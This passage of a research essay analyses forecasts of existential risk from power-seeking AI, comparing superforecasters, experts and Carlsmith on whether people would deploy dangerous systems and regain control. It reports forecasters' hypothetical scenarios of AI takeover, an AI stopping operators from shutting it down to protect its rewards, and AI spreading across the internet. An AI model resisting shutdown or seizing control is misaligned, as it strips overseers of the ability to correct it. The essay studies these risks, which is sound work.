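| Non-expert 9 | 15% | 1% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| AI expert 1 | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.00001% | 0.000009% |
| Non-expert 8 | 5% | below 0.5% | below 0.03% | no figure | well below 0.5% |
| AI expert 10 | 0.054% | 29% | 0.02% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
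| Non-expert 10 | 3% | 0.5% | 0.015% | 0.0002% | 20% or around 0% |
| AI expert 8 | 0.001% | 1% | 0.00001% | 0.000002% | 0.000002% |
| AI expert 2 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Carlsmith adjusted two of these rows. AI expert 10 had answered every question twice, for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged the answers. Non-expert 8's data showed 0.01% on several questions, but Carlsmith thought the review's text implied different answers, mostly looser bounds.

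The superforecasters' median for the deployment step was 30%, with the middle half of answers between about 5% and 50%. Their median for the non-correction step was 13.5%, with the middle half between about 1% and 29%. Including non-expert 8, who gave only an upper bound, lowers the non-correction median to 12%. The invited reviewers' medians, excluding Soares, were 65% for deployment and 50% for non-correction.

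The superforecasters disagree less than the invited reviewers in percentage points, but more in odds. The middle half of their answers spans fewer percentage points on both steps, and less than half as many on non-correction. The spread in odds is wider because many of their answers are close to zero. The odds at the top of their middle half are 19 times those at the bottom on deployment and about 40 times on non-correction, compared with about 14 and 16 times for the reviewers.

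Only two of the invited reviewers, Thorstad and Anonymous 2, put the probability of non-correction below 10%. Seven of the 21 superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

All 21 superforecasters have a lower product for the two human steps than Carlsmith's 26%. The median product is 1.6%, but it is unstable because the next one up is 5%. The highest, AI expert 3's 21%, is about the same as the invited reviewers' median.

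On average, the superforecasters consider the technology about as dangerous as Carlsmith does. Among the twenty who answered all of the first three premises, the median probability that all three are true is about 21%, the same as his. They differ from him almost entirely over what happens next, mostly whether people would let dangerous systems do great damage and then permanently lose control of them.

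The superforecasters also differ in which premise they are optimistic about, as Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 did. AI expert 6 gives 2% for deployment and 50% for non-correction, which multiply to 1%, while non-expert 3 gives 60% and 1%, which multiply to 0.6%. Non-expert 3 thinks that if the first three premises hold, a trillion-dollar disaster is more likely than not, but is almost sure that the world would recover. AI expert 6 thinks the disaster is very unlikely under the same premises, but gives the world an even chance of recovering if it happens.

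As with the invited reviewers, this kind of trade-off does not explain most of the spread. The rank correlation between the two answers is about 0.2, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few people.

AI expert 8's answers are the hardest to make sense of. If APS systems become possible, this forecaster is certain that there will be strong incentives to deploy them, and certain that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. Yet the same person puts the chance that deployed systems will do a trillion dollars of damage through misaligned power-seeking at one in 100,000. If there were a hundred deployments with equal and independent risks, each would need a risk of about one in ten million to produce that total, compared with about one in 280 to produce the panel's median of 30%.

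A number that low could come from great confidence in developers and regulators, or from a belief that such systems could not do so much damage whatever people did. AI expert 8 declined to make the review public, so readers can't tell which. AI experts 3, 4 and 6 also declined, while the other seventeen reviews are public. The four private reviews include those behind the lowest answer on deployment and the two highest on non-correction, which are among the answers that most need explaining.

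### What changed by May 2023

Good Judgment's final figures are the medians of everyone's last forecast, newcomers included.

| Premise | First answers, September 2022 | Final answers, May 2023 | Carlsmith, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| Deployment step | 30% | 25% | 65% |
| Non-correction step | 13.5% | 5% | 40% |
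| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Stated total | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

The medians may have fallen because the panel changed, rather than because the discussion persuaded people that humanity would regain control. Suppose that all 33 people answered in the end and that none of the original 21 changed their minds. The median would then be the seventeenth-lowest answer. Nine of the original 21 had already put non-correction at 5% or lower, so eight newcomers doing the same would bring the median down to 5%. On deployment, seven newcomers at 25% or lower would account for the whole change.

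Persuasion may still have happened, and it may have been larger than the medians show if some people raised their answers while others lowered theirs. Finding out would require comparing each person's first and last answers.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, between the two sets of forecasts. Those releases could easily have made people more confident that APS systems would arrive by 2070, even without a discussion. It is less clear how they should have affected people's views about correction.

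The product of the six medians fell by a factor of about four, from about 0.9% in the first round to 0.2% in the last, so by that measure the group became more optimistic. But its median stated total rose from 0.3% to 1%. This may be partly because a product of medians need not match any one person's view. Some people may also have stated totals that did not follow from their estimates for the steps, as a few clearly did in the first round.

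Carlsmith used the superforecasters' final medians to show how their views differ from his. The medians imply about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 and about a 0.5% chance of full disempowerment, while his own figures give about 14% and 5.4%. The two sides are quite close on the chance of a trillion dollars of damage because the superforecasters' higher numbers on the first three premises offset most of the effect of their lower number on deployment. They disagree much more about whether that damage would lead to full disempowerment.

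### AI experts and the others

The ten self-described AI experts have a median of 13.5% on the deployment step, and the eleven others have a median of 40%. On non-correction, the experts' median is 13.5% and the others' is 10%, or 15% without non-expert 8's upper bound. So the experts look more confident than the others that people would avoid a trillion-dollar failure, but the two groups look about equally confident that people would recover from one.

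The evidence for a difference between experts and non-experts is weak. Of the 110 possible pairs of one expert and one non-expert, the expert gave the lower deployment answer in 80 and the higher in 29, with one tie. Randomly splitting the same 21 people into groups of the same sizes would produce a gap in ranking at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. If the difference is real, perhaps people who know more about AI know more about how developers test their systems, or are less easily impressed by stories of machines seeking power.

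A single answer can also change the experts' median a lot. With ten answers, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which here are 7% and 20%. If the person who said 7% had said 30% instead, the median would have risen from 13.5% to 25%. Comparing the groups on all six premises makes it fairly likely that at least one gap will appear by chance. And the forecasters decided for themselves whether they were experts, so the label may reflect modesty as much as knowledge.

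Among the invited reviewers, Soares and Kokotajlo knew the field well and gave some of the highest answers on both steps. The two anonymous reviewers, who work in software and computer science, gave 10% and over 80% on deployment. These groups are too small to show which way, if any, knowledge of AI pushes people's answers to this question.

### Do six steps make the total too low?

Dividing a scenario into steps helps people see what has to happen, but it may also distort their answers. The extra survey question described two possible distortions and asked whether the forecasters' direct estimate of the scenario's overall probability would differ from the one they got by multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

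The first is a failure to condition. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the institutions dealing with AI will be competent, in which case each of the two human steps has a 10% chance of going wrong. If the institutions are incompetent, each step has an 80% chance of going wrong. The overall chance that the deployment step goes wrong is then 31%. If the forecaster pictures the same mixture of institutions when answering the next question, they will answer 31% again, and the product will be just under 10%.

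That is a mistake, because the damage is evidence about how competent the institutions are. The deployment step goes wrong in 31 of 100 cases, and the institutions are incompetent in 24 of those 31. Given the damage, the chance that people also fail to correct the problem is therefore 64%. The correct product is 31% times 64%, or about 20%, twice the first figure. The forecaster's only error was forgetting that the second question assumed the damage had already happened.

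The second way is a reluctance to give very high probabilities. If six steps each have a 95% chance of going wrong, the probabilities multiply to 74%. Someone who thinks 95% is too confident and writes 80% for each step gets 26%. More steps make the effect larger, which is why critics suspect that a long chain can make almost anything look unlikely.

These biases can also raise the total. Someone who is uncomfortable with very low probabilities may write 1% where 0.1% would be right, which raises the total tenfold. A low answer on non-correction is not necessarily an error. Permanently losing all power is much worse than a trillion dollars of damage, and a forecaster can take full account of the earlier failures and still think the world would recover.

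Carlsmith answered the charge with his three-premise version. If extra steps had lowered his estimate, merging them should have raised it, but the merged figure came out slightly lower. The two versions are not strictly comparable, but this is some evidence that the number of steps was not lowering his estimate. However, he already knew his first answer when he gave the second, so it may have influenced him.

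Twelve of the 21 superforecasters stated a total that matches, or nearly matches, the product of their own six answers. AI expert 3's answers, for instance, multiply to 7.8%, and the stated total was 7.7%. But most of these people probably got their totals by multiplying. AI expert 1, for example, is unlikely to have arrived at 0.000009% independently. Totals calculated this way would match even if every answer after the first were too low, so the matches are not evidence that the answers are right.

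AI expert 9's six answers multiply to about 0.4%, but the stated total is 15%, nearly forty times as high. AI expert 4's multiply to about 0.007%, but the stated total is 5%, about 700 times as high. Both totals are inconsistent with the experts' own answers. The total requires both human steps to go wrong, so it can't be higher than the product of those two answers, which is 6% for AI expert 9 and 0.35% for AI expert 4.

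To reach a total of 15%, AI expert 9 would have to raise the last three premises from 40%, 15% and 10% to about 60% each. AI expert 4 would have to raise them from 7%, 5% and 6% to about 53% each. Or both could keep their estimates for the premises and accept a much lower total. We can't tell from the arithmetic which set of numbers is closer to what they believe.

One possible explanation is that AI expert 4's last three answers give the overall chance of each event, when the questions asked for its chance given all the earlier events. All three are close to the stated total of 5%, which suggests this mistake but doesn't prove it. If 7% is the overall chance of a trillion dollars of damage and 5% is the overall chance of disempowerment, then the conditional answer on non-correction is 5/7, or about 71%. That would move AI expert 4 from one of the optimists on this step to the most pessimistic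 person on the panel. On the same reading, AI expert 9's 15% would become 15/40, or about 38%.

Three other people gave totals that differ from their products by smaller amounts. Non-expert 1 stated 5% where the product was 2.8%, and non-expert 9 stated 0.1% where it was 0.05%, so both totals were about twice the product. Non-expert 6 stated a lower total, 12%, where the product was 16%. AI expert 10's row is a poor test because it averages two sets of answers, and multiplying averages is not the same as averaging products. Non-expert 10 left the total open between 20% and almost nothing, which covers nearly the whole range of opinion on the panel.

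The answers on the last premise are another reason to suspect that some people misread the conditions. Forecasters were to assume the disempowerment and judge only how bad it would be. The median is 20% among the AI experts and above 95% among the others. AI expert 1 gave a 0.1% chance that it would be a catastrophe, which is very hard to defend even for someone who thinks, as Tarsney half suggested, that a future run by machines would be a good one. Writing down an overall probability instead of a conditional one would produce a number like that.

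Misreading alone cannot explain the panel's optimism, though. Excluding everyone who gave 10% or less on the last premise removes AI experts 1, 2, 4 and 9 and non-expert 8. The remaining sixteen have medians of 32.5% on deployment and 20% on non-correction, and their median product is about 6%. That is higher than for the full panel, but still far below the invited reviewers' 20% and Carlsmith's 26%.

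The separate questions about AGI provide a rougher comparison, because they skip the intermediate steps. In May 2023 the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by then, loss of control over it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Their final medians for Carlsmith's premises imply only about a 0.3% chance that all the later premises are true if APS systems are possible by 2070. Using their stated total of 1% instead of the product of the medians raises this to a little over 1%.

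Some of that gap is justified, because the AGI question allows another 130 years for things to go wrong. The forecasters also seem to have thought of AGI as more capable than APS systems, since they gave 80% to APS systems by 2070 and only half that to AGI, and more capable systems would be more dangerous. Carlsmith was not sure that the difference in definitions justified so large a gap. A twentyfold difference between a chain of medians and a direct question is about what one would expect if splitting a question into steps lowers people's estimates, but these two questions differ too much to separate that effect from the effects of the longer deadline and the more capable systems.

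### How far Carlsmith changed his mind

By the time the final answers came in, Carlsmith's own estimate of the total was above 10%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. He lowered his confidence only a little. He had read the written reviews and did not find their arguments very persuasive. He was also unsure how far to defer to the numbers alone, especially on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people who had looked at AI risk considered it lower than he did.

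He was even less inclined to defer to the panel on the last premise, where its 40% was furthest from his 95%. Whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe is mostly an ethical question, and a good record of predicting elections or wars doesn't particularly qualify someone to answer it. That seems right, but the argument doesn't apply to the two human steps, which are predictions about governments and companies and so closer to what superforecasters are good at.

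Carlsmith accepted that if higher numbers from the panel would have made him more worried, then to be consistent he had to become less worried when the numbers were lower. How much less depends on how surprising they were. Suppose, for example, that he started at 10%, thought there was a 70% chance that the panel would come in below him, and would have gone up to 15% otherwise. For his expectations to average out to 10%, he would have to go down to about 8% if the panel came in lower. If he had been 90% sure of the lower result, he would only have to go down to about 9.4%. He had not written down a forecast beforehand, but thought he would have considered lower numbers more likely.

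He became somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning because of the superforecasters' answers, and because investors and academic economists did not seem to expect the explosive growth that he thought advanced AI might bring.

He also suggested that forecasters may differ less in which considerations they know about than in how much weight they give each, and that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in the weighting. If so, their skill would not necessarily show in what they write. A reader could find the same familiar points in a good forecaster's review and a bad one's, and learn little from either about whose forecast to trust. His first reason for discounting the forecasts, that the written arguments did not move him, would then be a weak one.

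On the other hand, people learn to weigh considerations by finding out when they were wrong. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve soon enough to give them that feedback. Nobody has had feedback on whether humanity recovers after misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage, so superforecasters' judgment on that question may be no better than anyone else's. Specialists have the same problem, because the answer depends on what the systems can do, how regulators react and how companies behave under pressure, and nobody has a tested record of predicting all three together.

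Later evidence gives no clear reason to prefer either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions came from a separate 2022 tournament and covered other risks as well as AI. Similar accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show that both groups would do equally well on the human steps, but it weakens the case for siding with superforecasters simply because they are superforecasters.

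Forecasters with good records do not always give low probabilities of AI catastrophe. Lifland, one of the invited reviewers, discussed the report with Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, and expected a great deal of scepticism. But almost all of them seemed to put the chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5% or more, and many at 10% or more. The median superforecaster on Good Judgment's panel initially put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.3%. That outcome is slightly narrower, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

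## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, while Good Judgment was collecting its first answers. It was a much larger exercise, in which 169 people forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. The tournament did not use Carlsmith's premises, so its forecasts are only indirect evidence about the two human steps. But participants also had to write down their reasons, many of which concern whether people would hand power to dangerous systems and whether they could take it back.

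### Who took part and what earned a reward

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute. (Rose Hadshar and the institute reverse these figures in their post on the AI results, but they also report there that 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions.) About thirty of the experts specialised in AI.

Everyone first answered the questions alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters then discussed the questions online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second round of debate, after which people submitted new forecasts. Teams also wrote rationales summarising their members' main arguments, and good rationales could win prizes.

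The organisers could not reward forecasters for accuracy on questions that resolve as late as 2100, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own probability and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. This encourages accuracy only if people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting the world. Hadshar mentions evidence that this is true for short-term questions, but nobody knows whether it is true for long-term ones.

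People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of AI risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this score (16 people) and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (five people). Superforecasters scored better than experts because they predicted other superforecasters more accurately, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their advantage may come more from familiarity with each other's views than from better judgment.

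None of the tournament's 59 questions separately covered whether a developer would release an AI system after a warning, or whether people would regain control of one already causing harm. The two main AI questions were about catastrophe and extinction. Others were about technology, such as benchmark scores, the cost of training the largest models and the date of AGI. The tournament also had no conditional questions about extinction from AI.

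A survey after the tournament partly filled that last gap. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, assuming that AGI existed by 2070. AGI meant that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour or had transformed the world to a similar degree. Superforecasters gave 1%, and AI experts gave 6%. In the tournament itself, the superforecasters who answered the survey had given 0.225% for extinction from AI, and the experts who did had given 2%. Assuming AGI raised the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold, but only to 1%, so doubts about when AGI will arrive can explain only part of their optimism. The rest might come from confidence in alignment, in developers, in correction, or in the difficulty of killing everyone, but the survey didn't measure these separately. Because the survey estimates covered extinction from any cause, the part due to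 AI could be smaller.

### From catastrophe to extinction

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people at today's population, within five years. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander was unsure whether anything in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over several decades.

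Almost any extinction by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe, so dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast shows roughly how likely people thought a catastrophe would be to cause extinction. The table gives the medians from Hadshar and the resulting ratios.

| Group | Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
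| Superforecasters | AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI experts | AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts | AI extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts | Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 6% | 22% | 25% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap comes from the forecasts of catastrophe, which the experts consider 5.6 times as likely. Given a catastrophe, their probability of extinction is only 1.4 times as high. Taken at face value, the two groups disagree a good deal about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people and much less about whether extinction would follow.

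The tournament's questions were about deaths and Carlsmith's were about power, so the 18% and 25% are not estimates of the non-correction step. The similarity between the superforecasters' 18% and the 13.5% that Good Judgment's panel first gave for that step therefore means little.

An AI that permanently took control of the world but left most people alive would satisfy Carlsmith's fifth premise, but would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction in the tournament. Covid did many trillions of dollars of damage but killed well under 1% of humanity. An AI disaster of that size would pass Carlsmith's threshold for the deployment step but fall far short of the tournament's catastrophe. The ratio therefore starts and ends with much more extreme events than the non-correction step does.

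Alexander guessed which scenarios the forecasters had in mind when they rated catastrophe much more likely than extinction. People might fight a war against AI and win. AI might cause a disaster without the agency to go on and kill everyone, for instance by helping terrorists build a biological weapon. Or AI might defeat humanity and let the survivors live. Only the first is a clear case of correction. In the second there may be no power-seeking to correct, and in the third correction has failed. If 18 out of 100 AI catastrophes ended in extinction, 40 left survivors under permanent AI rule, and people recovered from the other 42, the tournament's ratio of extinction to catastrophe would be 18%, but humanity would have permanently lost control in 58% of the cases.

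The causes are also broader. Several teams discussed disasters caused by militaries that put AI into nuclear planning, or by criminals and careless users, and these need not involve a system that seeks power for itself.

The superforecasters' share rises from 1% for 2030 to 18% for 2100, which is another reason to doubt that it measures how well people respond. A simpler explanation is that the forecasters expect later systems to be more capable of killing everyone. If the share did measure how well people respond, they would be predicting that humanity gets much worse at responding during the century.

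Dividing medians can mislead in the same way as multiplying them. If three forecasters give 1%, 2% and 20% for catastrophe and 0.9%, 0.02% and 0.4% for extinction, the medians are 2% and 0.4%. Dividing them suggests that extinction makes up 20% of the catastrophe risk, but the forecasters' own shares are 90%, 1% and 2%.

Finally, forecasts of very unlikely events may depend heavily on how someone asks for them. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed members of the public about extinction, and their median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds and different example probabilities. One of the institute's employees, commenting on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be weaker among people who already had considered views or were used to probabilities. That is plausible,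 but a weaker effect could still matter. If the superforecasters' 0.38% had been 0.1%, their share for 2100 would have been 5% instead of 18%. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

### What the teams wrote about giving AI control

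The rationales show more than the ratio does about what forecasters thought of the human steps. Hadshar quotes from nine teams. Whether humans would empower advanced AI was one of the main points of disagreement, although more of the discussion was about timelines and how AI might kill people.

The optimists expected people to recognise the danger and hold back. One forecaster could not imagine anyone giving AI enough control over something dangerous to cause a catastrophe. A team wrote that "a human will always be kept in the loop". Both are predictions about how people will behave, made without an example of people behaving that way.

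One team argued that a military that weighed the risks and benefits would not give AI access to nuclear weapons. It reasoned that nuclear warfare involves delays that no computer can remove, so faster decisions would gain nothing, while an AI system could misread its sensors and start a war. Another team asserted that militaries were looking for ways to decide faster when they suspected a nuclear attack, and that this would lead them to build AI into the process, perhaps in the mistaken belief that it would make an accidental launch less likely.

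Two teams disagreed here about something people can investigate now, which is rare. Military doctrine, procurement and public statements would show how much commanders value speed, but neither team's quoted passage cites any of these.

Other pessimists thought that people would hand over responsibility to AI because it was efficient and convenient, and would end up letting it run systems they depended on to survive. Some pointed to the profit motive, and one team worried that a single careless developer would be enough. One forecaster suggested that people have little attention to spare for a collective danger when they might die of cancer or in a car accident. The same points could be made about any new technology, including ones that society has regulated well. They don't show how strong these tendencies would be in a company whose own engineers had told it that a system was dangerous.

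The most detailed deployment story is a fictional one in which a successor to Stuxnet, a real computer virus that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, is developed under lax safety rules. The successor passes a test in which it takes over industrial control systems and launches a nuclear war. It then decides to prove itself in reality and attacks on the first of May, under cover of the military parades. The story helps readers imagine how a military programme might go wrong, but it isn't evidence of how often one would.

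### Shutting systems down, and passing laws in time

Several teams expected people to fight back. One team argued that an AI trying to kill everyone would first need control of mining, chip supply chains and robot factories, and that people would try to destroy these while the AI was acquiring them. The team listed countries whose armed forces might take part, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan. This resembles Aschenbrenner's argument about missiles and data centres, and neither accounts for the possibility that governments would hesitate to strike.

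Another team thought AI systems would have many weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and that attacks would therefore slow the development of AGI and sometimes reverse it. It noted that researchers had already shown how to corrupt the training data of systems for image classification, speech recognition and language processing, and that a system in a server farm could be sabotaged. Its claim about weaknesses is among the better supported in the rationales. The same weaknesses could help people disable a dangerous system, provided it had not fixed them or copied itself elsewhere. A few forecasters hoped for built-in fail-safes, or for other AI systems that would keep a misaligned one in check.

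The pessimists answered that a capable system would expect people to shut it down. One team's AI expert described a system that interferes with the process that gives it rewards. If its operators noticed, they would want to reprogram it or switch it off, so the system could protect its rewards only by stopping them. Others thought that people would react too slowly if the system improved suddenly, or that it might spread through computers connected to the internet. These arguments are deduced from assumptions about future systems, and in 2022 there was little direct evidence to test them.

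Forecasters disagreed most plainly about regulation, but gave the least argument for their views on it. In one team, the optimists thought that regulation and control would develop if AI became a risk, while the pessimists "did not seem to think that regulation was possible". A member of another team suggested that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws steering research in safer directions. None of the passages on regulation that Hadshar quotes mentions a past case, although aviation, nuclear power, medicines and chemical weapons would have been relevant. The passages also don't discuss how long a law takes to pass after a disaster, and much of the non-correction step depends on that.

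One team did cite data on whether safety work was keeping up. In an earlier forecasting tournament on the platform Hypermind, participants had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The team rightly called this an isolated data point. It is relevant to whether researchers would have a fix ready when people needed one, and only indirectly to whether developers would use it.

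### The trouble with reaching every island

The forecasters gave more figures for their claims about the logistics of extinction than for their claims about human behaviour. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples. The uncontacted peoples alone number twice the survivors needed to avoid extinction under the tournament's definition. Killing everyone would mean searching islands, deserts and jungles, which would take a lot of resources. Other forecasters replied that AGI might develop technologies that nobody has thought of yet, or might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

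These figures are good reasons to consider extinction less likely than catastrophe, but poor reasons to expect people to keep control. One team argued that an AI attacking humanity would have no reason to exterminate tribal communities in places like Papua New Guinea because, like raccoons, they would not threaten it. But an AI that can safely ignore the remaining humans has already defeated everyone who could have stopped it. Someone convinced by the team's argument could therefore put the probability of extinction well below 1% and still assign 90% to Carlsmith's non-correction step.

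Some of the superforecasters' confidence that humanity will survive is therefore unrelated to confidence in human institutions. It is impossible to say how much, because the teams didn't state how far each argument changed their forecasts.

### Four months of debate, and few changes of mind

The organisers had hoped that incentives and long discussion would bring people closer together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither side materially moved the other, even among the most active participants. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few forecasters whether they wanted to change their answers, and they mostly didn't.

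Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they note that participants strongly worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were. The difference between their long-range and short-range forecasts fits this explanation, but it also fits the view that AI will look fairly ordinary until it becomes very dangerous, which some of them held.

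Participants offered a simpler explanation, that there had been little argument to change anyone's mind. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more concerned about AI than most, thought the persuasion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked each person to focus on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey wanted to concentrate on a few points that might settle the disagreement, such as when an unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly AI would pass human ability. He said the persuasion phases lasted nearly three months, with most of the benefit coming in the first couple of weeks.

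McCluskey also noticed no experts who knew machine learning in depth, though participants saw only a small fraction of one another. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype that would disappoint people, as earlier hype had. McCluskey's main success was in persuading someone who doubted that an AI could understand cause and effect, and who became less sure after reading the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. McCluskey guessed that about half of the remaining disagreement over AI's impact this century was about how powerful the technology would become. If so, participants did much of their debating without getting to how people would react.

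Other participants were harsher. In comments that readers collected below Hadshar's post, one estimated that only about a third of the team had joined the discussion, and recalled a teammate who held that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another had seen people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Damien Laird, who also took part, doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A further participant, whose team consisted of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, commented on the institute's announcement that replies had taken more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the subject.

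These recollections come from a few people who chose to comment, and people with complaints are more likely to do so. However, their accounts agree on the main point, and the dropout rates support it. According to another comment on the institute's announcement, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts left before the end.

Poor discussion can't fully explain the failure to converge, since even the most active participants hardly changed their minds. But it does make that failure weaker evidence about the arguments. If a superforecaster never read a serious case that developers would ignore a warning, an unchanged forecast doesn't show that the case is unconvincing. The institute has since run a smaller project on AI alone, with 22 people.

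The experts were also more likely than the superforecasters to have attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long treated AI as a leading threat (about 42% had, compared with 9%). The question materials listed earlier estimates of AI risk, including Carlsmith's, and several of them were 5%. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated these figures as the alarmist end of the range and been reluctant to go higher. If so, the tournament's estimates are less independent of Carlsmith's than they look.

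### How the short-term forecasts turned out

This tournament included the 38 short-term questions on which superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute now counts 172 questions in all, presumably because many of the original 59 asked about several dates. The clearest result in its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) is that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

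| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

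The results on climate technology weaken the case for trusting the experts over the superforecasters about AI. Both groups were too optimistic, but the experts were further off. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend.

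The errors about AI mostly concern Carlsmith's first premise. A forecaster who expected too little progress by 2025 has reason to expect powerful systems sooner, but no direct reason to change their estimate of whether companies would deploy them against advice. Faster progress does affect correction indirectly, by leaving less time for it. Several of the tournament's pessimists had made that argument, so the results slightly support their view of correction.

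The organisers had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term views deserved more weight. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A real connection could still exist but be hard to detect. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so almost anyone could do well on them, and 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly. Even a precise measure would have tested forecasts of things like benchmark scores and hydrogen prices, which are very different from whether people would deploy misaligned AI and fail to stop it.

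More questions resolve in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. The other AI questions the institute lists for that year cover research spending, employment, the software industry's share of the American economy and the date of the first publicly known advanced AI. None of the 2030 questions covers whether a developer ignored a warning or whether anyone managed to shut down a dangerous system.

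## Two studies of what would change forecasters' minds

The XPT left it unclear whether people had failed to agree because the arguments were unpersuasive or because they had barely argued. In April and May 2023 its organisers tried again with 22 people and a single topic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

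The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would shift someone's forecast. Many cruxes concern warnings from AI systems and how governments or developers would respond, so they are relevant to the two human steps, although the study did not use Carlsmith's premises.

### Eight weeks of argument

Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. In the XPT, all eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for good rationales and a collaborative manner. The organisers expected the other eleven, the "concerned" group, to put the risk above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. The organisers began their search for this group with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because the organisers picked people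 who disagreed, the gap between the groups does not show how divided forecasters are in general.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and suggest cruxes. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists.

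Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. As in the XPT, an AI takeover that left most people alive would not count by itself.

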